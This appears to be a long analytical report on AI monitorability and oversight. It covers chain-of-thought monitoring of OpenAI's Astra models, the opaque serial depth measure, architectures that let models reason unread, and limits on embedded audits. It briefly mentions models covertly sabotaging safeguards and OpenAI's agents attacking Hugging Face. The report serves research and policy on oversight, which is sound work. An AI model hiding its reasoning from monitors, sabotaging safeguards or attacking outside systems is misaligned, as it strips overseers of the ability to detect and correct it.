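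The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI found harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year the chain of thought very probably won't be able to do the job labs now give it.

### What caused the fall

A fall in monitorability isn't enough to identify its cause, because a lab can change the architecture, data, training methods and size of a model all at once, and any of them might affect how much the model writes down. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture contributing significantly.

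This view and Pachocki's could both be right. Pachocki predicted that monitoring would get harder even without new architectures, and in the remarks Kahn quotes, he didn't deny that architecture had contributed to Astra's results.

On 10 November OpenAI published its own study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), with Pachocki among its supervising authors. The researchers examined two proxies for monitorability: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought shows.

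| What changes | Effect that the researchers report |
|---|---|
| Better pretraining, measured by lower perplexity | Better reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Some changes to the architecture | Better reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the chain of thought |
| Training on data written by models | Can increase control over the chain of thought |

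Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and lower is better. The researchers conclude from these results that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable.

OpenAI has confirmed that some architectural changes help a model reason without writing. The study's summary doesn't identify those changes or quantify their contribution to Astra's results. The study also didn't settle whether Astra is looped. Almost a month later, draganover (2026) cited it in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and still wrote that Astra was "reportedly" a looped transformer.

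The other findings support Pachocki's prediction. If better pretraining alone lets a model do more without writing out its reasoning, monitorability would fall even at a lab that never changed its architecture. Astra's greater control over its chain of thought also fits the findings about reinforcement learning and model-written data better than it fits looping.

Wang and colleagues call both proxies imperfect. Inc. Russia, which summarised the study, reports that models with more control over their chains of thought were not always better at avoiding detection. It also cites an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation for the same result.

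Outsiders have tried to measure what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* measures this by how long the tasks Astra can complete would take a person. Astra did badly on some short puzzles, such as sudoku, but reached the maximum score on so many other tasks that the usual way of fitting a curve gave no useful answer. The paper therefore assumes that Astra would fail three hypothetical sets of harder tasks, which would take people 32, 64 and 128 hours. This gives an estimate of 60 minutes, with an interval from 11 minutes to 5.9 hours. Because the interval is so wide and depends on hypothetical tasks, the estimate is a weak basis for any claim about architecture.

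### How to measure opaque serial depth

Pachocki's remark about depth refers to something researchers had tried to define a few months earlier. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations a model can carry out without passing through something a person can interpret.

Counting layers would be simpler, but there is no agreed definition of a layer in an unfamiliar architecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the whole computation into small operations that each take at most two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The result is a circuit, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Many circuits can compute the same function *f*, so they use the shallowest:

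$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

Here *C* is any circuit that computes *f*, and *P* is any path through it. The definition also limits the size of the circuit, because otherwise a huge table of every possible input and its answer would count as a shallow way to compute any function.

Operations that can happen at the same time don't add to the depth. To add eight numbers, a circuit adds four pairs, then two pairs of the results, then the last two, which takes three rounds. Adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* rounds. A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a depth of nine. Its first hidden layer needs two operations in a row (multiply, then apply a simple function), its second needs four (multiply, add in two rounds, apply the function), and its output needs three (multiply, add in two rounds).

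Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large model, but the depth of any correct circuit is an upper bound on the minimum depth. Google DeepMind has released a program that calculates such a bound in seconds from the model's code. It doesn't need trained weights, so a lab can check a design before training begins.

Redwood Research gives an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer that uses full attention, with *L* layers, a hidden state of *d* numbers and a context of *S* tokens:

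$$\text{depth} \approx L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\right)$$

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "round up". The terms with logarithms come mostly from the long sums in each layer. The 17 is the sum of 8 for various short operations, 7 for attention heads that are 128 numbers wide (128 is 2⁷), and 2 because the formula assumes the feed-forward network is four times as wide as the hidden state.

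Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context of 2²⁰ tokens, or about a million. Its depth is

$$60 \times (4 \times 13 + 20 + 17) = 60 \times 89 = 5{,}340$$

The table shows how some changes to this model would affect the result.

| Design | Depth |
|---|---|
| Original model | 5,340 |
| Context twice as long | 5,400 |
| Hidden state twice as wide | 5,580 |
| 20 of the 60 layers run three times, the rest once | 8,900 |
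| All 60 layers run twice | 10,680 |
| 120 ordinary layers | 10,680 |
| 1,000 reasoning steps passed on as hidden states | 5,340,000 |

Making the model wider or letting it read longer texts hardly changes its depth. Looping every layer twice adds as much depth as doubling the number of layers. Hidden-state reasoning can add much more, because each step adds the depth of a full pass through the network.

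### What counts as readable

The measure depends heavily on which parts of the computation count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to whoever uses the measure. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information in a given part, and whether the lab trained that part to imitate human writing or to satisfy human readers.

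Redwood Research turned the second test into a more specific rule. Under this rule, a model's tokens count as readable if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or computer code. The lab must not then add new kinds of output with no human meaning, or directly modify the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. Redwood also requires that no training signal pass backwards through the tokens from later calculations, since that could gradually turn them into a private code.

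Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't break the rule, even if it garbles the chain of thought. Redwood designed the rule this way so that a lab can calculate a model's depth before training begins. The drawback is that a model could count as shallow even when nobody can follow what it writes.

The next table sets out how depth grows under several designs.

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
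|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | With the number of layers, and very slowly with width and context |
| Linear attention, as in Kimi K3 | Moderately higher than in a comparable ordinary transformer |
| Recurrent network that must process tokens in order | With the length of the text |
| Looped transformer | With the number of passes |
| Hidden-state reasoning | With the number of reasoning steps |
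| Memory that stores hidden states and that the model can rewrite | No limit based on the model's size |
| Text diffusion that passes on only text | Same as one pass |
| Text diffusion that also passes on hidden states, as in DiffusionGemma | With the number of passes, under Redwood's rule |

Linear attention carries a running summary from token to token, as a recurrent network does, but a computer can also get the same result in fewer sequential steps by processing many tokens in parallel. The measure counts the steps in this parallel method.

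Under Redwood's rule, DiffusionGemma counts as deep because its hidden lists of numbers aren't text. Engels and colleagues argue that people can often interpret those lists. Redwood values that kind of research but doubts it can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and expects it to work less well on larger models.

### What "within a factor of two of GPT-4" tells outsiders

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so nobody outside the company can convert Pachocki's ratio into an absolute depth. The depth also depends on the method used to calculate it. For the small open model Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,490 by hand, and their program gave 5,728. Redwood, whose definition allows each operation to do more, calculated 1,954. A lab that used different methods for the two models could report a ratio more than double, or less than half, the correct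 one.

The comparison also leaves out the models between GPT-4 and Astra. Redwood thinks it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If GPT-5.6 Sol were two-thirds as deep as GPT-4, and Astra twice as deep as GPT-4, Astra would be three times as deep as Sol, the model it replaced. These hypothetical numbers are consistent with Pachocki's statement.

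Even doubling a model's depth would be a large change by historical standards. Redwood found that in open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If labs increase parameters with the square root of training computation, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, depth grows with the eighth root of that computation. Doubling the depth would then take 256 (2⁸) times as much computation. If computation keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, that would take three to four years, whereas a lab can get the same increase at once by running every layer twice.

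Depth grew slowly because labs found they could instead let models reason for longer by having them write more. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the first results that gave the company confidence in this approach to mid-2023. The extra reasoning passed through text, so it added nothing to opaque serial depth.

Another objection to Pachocki's figure is that limiting the depth per token does not necessarily limit the depth of a whole answer. The 60-layer model in the example has a depth of 5,340 operations per token. If it also passed a hidden state from the last layer back to the first after each token, the depth per token would stay the same, but a 1,000-token answer could contain an unread chain of 5.34 million operations, even if the model also wrote readable text.

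Looped models can have this problem in a form that is easy to miss. If each pass reads only the cache entries that the same pass made for earlier tokens, the limit holds for the whole answer. But if the designers save memory by letting the first pass read entries that the last pass made, information can travel from the end of the network back to the beginning without appearing in the text, and the depth grows with every token. Designers have a practical reason to avoid this, because such a model can't process all the tokens of a training text at once. A lab could say in one sentence whether anything except written tokens passes from later layers to earlier ones.

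### Where the measure goes wrong

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the best-known example of a misleading result. Each of its 61 layers twice runs a short calculation that repeatedly rescales a small set of numbers, and each run adds 100 to the depth. Together these runs contribute

$$61 \times 2 \times 100 = 12{,}200$$

Redwood found no open model that writes a chain of thought with a depth above 17,000, so this is a large amount. But each calculation takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't do any reasoning worth monitoring. Leaving out these calculations makes the longest path 25% shorter. Redwood calls the high result a flaw in its definition.

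A lab with a similar quirk in a secret architecture could explain it without revealing much, by saying only that a certain part of the longest path uses very little computation and no learned weights. Kimi K3 is harder to classify. Redwood considers the extra depth from its Kimi Delta Attention somewhat worrying, but probably less so than the same depth from additional layers.

The measure can also be too low. AI agents that exchange hidden states instead of text can do a lot of unread work in parallel with only a small increase in depth. Redwood therefore suggests also tracking the total computation done without readable text.

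The most important limitation is that depth describes only what an architecture allows. Two models with the same architecture have the same depth, even if one has learned to do far more before it writes a token. OpenAI's finding about pretraining suggests that models do learn to do more before writing a token as they improve. A low depth is therefore weak evidence that a particular model is easy to monitor, while a very high depth is good evidence that its architecture no longer requires it to write out long reasoning.

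### Reporting depth without publishing the design

On 10 September, a week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) made a three-part recommendation for what AI companies should disclose.

The first is regular reports, checked by an outside party, on how much hidden reasoning or communication a company's architectures allow. Redwood suggests opaque serial depth as the least intrusive measure. Each report would give a rough distribution of this depth across all the company's general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. It would include internal prototypes, because a design is easier to abandon early in its development. To make the figures comparable, companies would publish their method and could express depth as a multiple of an open model's.

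The second part is evidence about monitorability, which outside experts would review about every six months. Redwood wants them to see unredacted results, run their own experiments, and publish their findings with any trade secrets removed. The third part is a published policy on which kinds of architecture would concern the company, what evidence would reassure it, and how it would weigh performance against monitorability.

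Redwood says the outside party would not necessarily have to see the architecture and could instead interview employees, as long as the company gave staff a way to report false statements to it. Interviews keep the design confidential, but they are weaker than a direct check. An interviewer may not know which question would expose a mistake. Few employees may understand the whole architecture, and those who do may be loyal to the company. Evaluators working inside the company could check the calculation against the code.

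Redwood acknowledges that its proposal would require companies to share some intellectual property, but considers this justified by the public interest. How much they would give away depends on how precise the figures are. Suppose a company reported a depth of exactly 5,340 for a model with a context of about a million tokens. A rival that assumed an ordinary transformer with a width between 4,096 and 16,384 could work out that it has 57 to 63 layers. If the company instead reported only that its model was one and a half times as deep, rounded to the nearest half, as an open model with a depth of 5,340, the same rival could narrow the count only to about 75 to 105 layers, assuming a width of 8,192. It couldn't tell whether these were separate layers or a smaller number that the model runs more than once.

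Either figure would be of little use to a competitor, since the number of layers is one of the easier things to find by experiment. Reports on prototypes could help competitors much more. If a company reported a depth in the millions for a model near the frontier, every rival would learn that hidden-state reasoning works at scale, which could save them months of doubt. The company could limit this help to rivals by giving the outside party the figure at once and publishing it later, but the public would then learn of a worrying design only after the company had developed it further.

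The next table lists facts that would help overseers most, with an estimate of what each would reveal to competitors.

| Fact to disclose | Why overseers need it | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, as a rounded multiple of an open model's | Limits how much reasoning can happen before the next token | A range for the number of layers, counting repeats |
| Whether hidden states pass from later layers back to earlier ones | Decides whether the limit holds for a whole answer | Whether the lab uses hidden-state reasoning |
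| Largest number of passes through any looped layers | Some designs can loop more on harder problems | That the model loops |
| Whether memories and messages between agents are readable text | Depth can miss hidden communication | The broad design of the agent system |
| Whether the lab distilled the model from a deeper one | A shallow model might inherit skills it couldn't have learned while people could read its reasoning | One step of the training recipe |
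| Performance without a chain of thought, compared with earlier models | Measures what the model does, not only what it could do | Little about the architecture |

The last item could also help separate the effect of architecture from that of better pretraining. If a lab plotted performance without a chain of thought against perplexity for its past models, a new model well above the trend would suggest that something other than pretraining had changed. draganover wants every leading lab to publish this relationship and says OpenAI has already done so. Redwood proposes a similar comparison, using overall ability instead of perplexity, as an alternative to reporting depth. However, the comparison's reliability depends on the quality of the tests, and a lab can't run it until it has trained the model.

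OpenAI's statements since September cover part of this list. Pachocki's ratio partly answers the question about depth, but it came without a method or a published reference model. The system card and the November study give evidence about performance and monitorability that outsiders could not have produced with the same access to past models. OpenAI would give up little secrecy by also confirming whether Astra loops and whether anything other than text passes between its tokens, because the press has already reported the looping and other labs have published their own looped designs.

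## Giving auditors access without publishing

A lab that won't say publicly whether its model uses looped layers can still show the design to an outside auditor, who tells the public what the design means for safety. How much the auditor can vouch for depends on what the lab lets them see, how long they have access, and what they are allowed to publish.

### What each kind of access can establish

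Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send a model questions can't examine it properly. They wanted auditors to see the weights, the calculations inside the network, and the lab's code, data and documents. Their argument suggests four levels of access.

| What the auditor gets | What they can establish | What stays uncertain |
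|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often the model fails on the questions they chose | Rare failures, and what caused the ones they found |
| Output scores and fine-tuning | How close the model came to a different answer, and which abilities its safety training hides | Whether fine-tuning uncovered an ability or taught it |
| Activations (the numbers computed inside the network) and weights | What information each layer holds, which inputs trigger failures, and the architecture itself | How the lab trained the model and how it uses it internally |
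| Design documents, code and staff interviews | How the lab trains and monitors its models, and which results it left unpublished | Anything the lab withholds or its staff don't know |

Suppose an auditor with outputs only sends 3,000 questions and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is

$$(1-p)^{3000}$$

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the model fails less than once in a thousand questions. On a service that answers a million similar questions a day, that still allows almost 1,000 failures a day, and the result says nothing about questions unlike those in the test.

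An auditor with the weights can search for failures more efficiently. They can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the chance of a harmful answer, and repeatedly adjust the input to increase that chance. They can also train a simple classifier on the hidden states to find out whether the model represents information that doesn't appear in its output, such as whether a conversation looks like a test.

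API access also leaves auditors dependent on the lab for basic facts. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that auditors often can't verify which version of a model they are testing or whether it behaves the same way for customers, and that the lab can watch their work and cut off their access. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

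METR had somewhat better access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) reports having access to the final model, a "railfree" version, raw chains of thought, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post.

Auditors would miss some risks even with unlimited access to a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Auditors can check these procedures only from inside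 the company.

For this reason, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and 47 co-authors want audits to cover whole companies. Their paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), defines such an audit as rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The audit would include internal use of models, information security and how the company makes safety decisions.

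Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems and roughly matches current practice, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. AAL-4 is continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

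These levels don't match the four kinds of access one-to-one, because an auditor who has the weights for one afternoon can offer little assurance, and an auditor can check some important claims with only modest access. To check a model's opaque serial depth, for example, an auditor needs the code that defines the network but not the trained weights.

### The four audits OpenAI agreed to

According to thezvi, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators working inside the company employee-level access before OpenAI did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

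| Auditor | What it will examine | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant code and data, monitoring systems, approved staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what OpenAI's own tests missed | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
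| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it will analyse with its own software |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they will be able to see reasoning and rewards from reinforcement learning runs and query intermediate versions of models. METR will set its own priorities within the selected run. It may also assess OpenAI's monitoring systems, but the two had not agreed on the scope.

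Transluce has a narrower job and has published its terms in the most detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will work on site for six weeks from early December and will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve each staff member. It isn't paying Transluce, but it is covering computing costs and providing equipment and a workspace. The two organisations intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027.

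Goodfire's work looks less like an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to debug training, though ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will also publish what it learns. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public will learn less from it about whether they are safe.

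### Redaction, attestation and reporting gaps

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's two reports, even if that information is evidence for their conclusions, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can check. Transluce has similar rights. It will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and it will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

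These terms improve on an earlier pilot. For three weeks in July and August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had.

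The new terms could work reasonably well for an architecture. Suppose Apollo finds that one feature of a model's design lets the model reason at length without writing anything down. OpenAI could remove the description of that feature as intellectual property, but Apollo could still publish its conclusion and say that readers can't check the evidence. Overseers would get the warning, and rivals would learn little about how to build the feature.

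The terms work much less well for prototypes, because Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the worrying feature existed only in such a model, Transluce could tell the board committee but not the public. The architecture reports that Redwood proposed would cover such models.

Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If the records are inconclusive, it could ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

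This rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or a misunderstood remark, and an attestation gives the public a formal statement that OpenAI can't easily disown. But it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report when there is little written evidence for it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's September principles for assessors also let the company delay the publication of findings while it fixes problems. This delay is normal for security flaws but makes less sense for an architecture that is hard to monitor, because a lab can't fix that in a few weeks.

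### How far this falls short of employee-level access

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the auditors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

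Time may limit auditors as much as access does. METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days on site when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

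Three safety researchers who recently left OpenAI also see the scheme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. thezvi writes that OpenAI fired all three, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration, and that the firings may discourage other employees from speaking freely to auditors. He also notes that none of the four audits checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

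OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said auditors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Companies have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who later joins a competitor takes along whatever they learned. But that concern doesn't explain every limit on auditors' access. Asking an unlisted employee whether a safety test took place is unlikely to reveal trade secrets, although reading messages about the test may reveal some.

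The limits matter more for some conclusions than for others. If Apollo finds one clear case of a model sabotaging OpenAI's safeguards, that finding is valid even if Apollo saw little else. But one of the claims Apollo is assessing is that models have not attempted this during internal use, which nobody can confirm by examining only some models and dates. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers think the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

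None of the four audits is specifically about architecture. Apollo's comes closest, because it will assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at sabotage. OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo to protect intellectual property, and the code that defines a new architecture would be an obvious candidate. Apollo's second report, on detectability, will be much more useful if Apollo discloses whether its team saw that code.

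### An audit that needed open weights

A November 2026 study of electricity grids shows what auditors can do when they don't have to negotiate for access. Grid operators have to decide how much each generator should produce to minimize total cost while keeping all equipment within its limits. This calculation, AC optimal power flow, is slow, so researchers have trained neural networks to approximate it. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026) tested whether such networks give the same answer when the same grid is described differently.

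They defined 13 harmless changes, such as listing the grid's components in a different order or splitting one generator's entry into two. If *f* is the model, *d* the original description, *T* the change, and *P* the step that matches the new answer to the original components, the discrepancy is

$$\Delta = \max_{c}\ \frac{\text{average of } |P f(T d) - f(d)| \text{ for output } c}{10^{-6}}$$

Here *c* stands for each of four outputs: the size and angle of the voltages, and two kinds of power. A model fails if Δ exceeds 1. Nobody needs to know the right answer to run this test, because two different answers to the same problem show that the model depends on how the problem is written.

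The researchers tested 17 configurations, and every one failed at least six of the 13 tests. Two of them, GridSFM-Open and LUMINA-2M, came with trained weights, so the researchers also made an untrained copy of each with the same design and random weights. On an overall measure across five grids, each trained model passed and failed the same tests as its untrained copy. GridSFM passed one and LUMINA passed four.

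Training had therefore not removed any of the failures, which suggests they came from the design or from how the software prepares its data. The discrepancies were usually larger after training, in 55 of 60 comparisons for GridSFM and 50 of 58 for LUMINA. But this doesn't show that training made the models worse, because an untrained network can look consistent just by giving nearly the same answer to every input.

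Peng and Jagadeesan Nair used GridSFM's source code to trace the first discrepancies to an indexing bug and three questionable choices in how the software prepares the data. They haven't yet tested a repaired model. Reordering the rows of a file changed the generating cost implied by GridSFM's answers by a median of 23.4% of the correct cost. That figure measures how sensitive the model is to row order, but not how much money an operator would lose, because the answers weren't physically possible.

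The study also shows that anyone with a model's published code and training recipe can build an untrained copy and look for inconsistencies in the design, even without the weights. To test what the model has learned, they need its weights and the exact steps that prepare its inputs.

As a compromise, Peng and Jagadeesan Nair propose that groups that keep their weights private run the public tests themselves and publish a signed or hashed record of the results, including the worst failures. A signature shows who published the record, and a hash shows whether anyone changed it later. Neither shows that the group ran the tests honestly or used the model it sells, so a group could test five versions and publish results only for the best one.

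A lab could make a record of test results more convincing by publishing a hash of its model's weights before an auditor chooses the test cases. The auditor would still need a way to confirm that the results came from those weights.

### Secure environments

A lab can let auditors run their own tests on a computer they can't copy anything from. The lab loads the weights, the auditor supplies the test code, and somebody checks what leaves the machine. OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood used a simple version of this. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the premises.

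An auditor in this position still has to trust that the lab loaded the right model, though special hardware can reduce this problem. Some chips keep the model encrypted in memory and use the manufacturer's built-in key to sign a report containing a hash of the software they are running. If the hash also covers the weights, the auditor can compare it with the hash the lab published earlier.

In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu and colleagues found that confidential computing slowed most typical requests to a language model by less than 7%. However, the auditor has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break earlier hardware of this kind.

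A lab can use such a machine to hide its architecture from the auditor as well, by allowing only agreed tests and releasing only the results. This would work for a single number such as a benchmark score, but poorly for finding unexpected problems, because auditors need to examine intermediate results and change their tests as they learn more.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing its weights, and without anyone having to trust a chip. The lab first publishes a commitment, a hash *h* of the weights *W* combined with a secret random number *r*. The random number prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the weights. When the auditor sends an input *x*, the lab returns an answer *y* and a proof that it knows some *W* and *r* for which

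$$h = \text{Hash}(W, r) \quad \text{and} \quad y = f_W(x)$$

The auditor can check the proof quickly. A lab that swapped in a different model would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof.

The function *f* in the second equation is the architecture, and in the usual kind of proof the auditor has to know it. The software turns the network into a long list of equations, one set for each operation, and the auditor checks the proof against that list. These proofs therefore suit a lab that has published its design and wants to protect its weights. A lab whose main secret is the design could instead treat the whole network as a secret program running on a general-purpose virtual computer. This reveals little more than a limit on the length of the calculation, but the proof takes far more computation.

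Even ordinary proofs cost a lot. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof itself took up less than 200 kilobytes. At that rate, 1,000 test questions would take

$$1{,}000 \times 15 \text{ minutes} = 250 \text{ hours}$$

or more than ten days, on a model much smaller than today's leading ones. Newer methods are probably faster, but they would have to improve enormously to compete with secure hardware. Proof systems also usually replace a model's normal arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so the model in the proof may not behave exactly like the one customers use.

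A proof about one of a model's answers doesn't show how the lab trained the model. Gensyn's bit-by-bit checks can show that, but only if the lab publishes its training data.

### What confidential access can't replace

Private audits limit the number of people who look. Suppose an embedded team has a 50% chance of noticing a particular flaw, while an outside group working on published weights has only a 5% chance. Fourteen such groups working independently would have about the same chance as the embedded team, since

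$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$$

A popular open model attracts many more than fourteen. Real groups are less independent than this, because they read the same papers and use the same tests, but they also bring interests that no lab would think to recruit for. But an embedded team can find problems in training records and monitoring systems that thousands of people with only the weights would not see. Transluce says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public transparency and oversight.

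OpenAI also selected the four organisations, approves Transluce's staff, decides which employees Apollo may talk to, and rules on requests for more access. All four may do excellent work, but an auditor who hopes for a broader agreement later has a reason to avoid conflict with the lab, and readers can't tell how much that affected a report. A lab could reduce this doubt by letting an outside body pick the auditors, or by agreeing in advance to a second audit regardless of what the first one finds.

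Outsiders who work on published material don't need any of this. ARC Prize didn't need Sapient's approval to show that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's two-part network contributed little. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair could report an indexing bug in GridSFM and cite the exact version of the code that contains it, so anyone can check their report.

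## Public safety arguments and legal rules

Publishing a model lets anyone check it or misuse it, so the public has a stake in what a lab releases, separate from the lab's profits. Weights and design ideas carry different risks, though much of the debate treats openness as a single choice. Someone who downloads the weights can use the model the same day, whereas someone with only the design must first find the money, chips and data to train a model.

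### The case for withholding weights

According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Dario Amodei argues against releasing the weights of powerful models because the developer can then no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. People who have the weights can train a model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and can run it without the lab's filters.

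The safeguards on closed models fail too. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) concedes this but compares an open model to a pistol left on a table and a closed one to a pistol locked in a cabinet. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, adds that anyone harmed by a closed model has a company to hold liable, as Hugging Face did after OpenAI's agents attacked it. But that attack is also evidence against relying on secrecy, because OpenAI had never released those agents' weights.

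The safety benefit of withholding a model's weights depends on what people can already download. If an equally capable open model exists, releasing another adds little danger. The most capable open models trail the best closed ones by several months, so a lab that withholds the weights of a frontier model probably gives defenders that much time to prepare, but not permanent protection.

What those months are worth depends on how defenders use them. Suppose a new model can find a certain set of software flaws, and maintainers with early access fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. After six months they have fixed

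$$1 - 0.8^6 \approx 74\%$$

of them before attackers can run a similar model without restrictions. If maintainers fix only 5% a month, the figure is 26%. Withholding weights does the most good when a lab also gives defenders access, as Anthropic did when it offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

### How much a published design speeds up other developers

A published design adds to the danger indirectly, by letting every developer, including careless and malicious ones, build a model of a given ability with less computation. A paper about attention, for example, can't itself be used to write malware.

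A rough limit on this effect follows from the compute multiplier *m*. Suppose the computation a developer can afford grows by a factor of *g* each year, and secrecy would keep the design from that developer for an extra *T* months. Publication then brings forward the date at which the developer reaches a dangerous ability by at most

$$\min\left(12\,\frac{\ln m}{\ln g},\ T\right) \text{ months}$$

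The first term is the time the developer would otherwise need to gain the same advantage by buying more computation. The second applies because publication makes no difference once others know the secret. The next table gives the first term for two kinds of developer. One is a leading developer whose computation grows by a factor of 4.1 each year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. The other has a fixed budget, so its computation grows only because chips get cheaper. This example assumes that chips provide 30% more computation per dollar each year.

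| Compute multiplier | Leading developer | Developer with a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.4 months | 2 months |
| 1.25 | 2 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 32 months |
| 10 | 20 months | almost 9 years |

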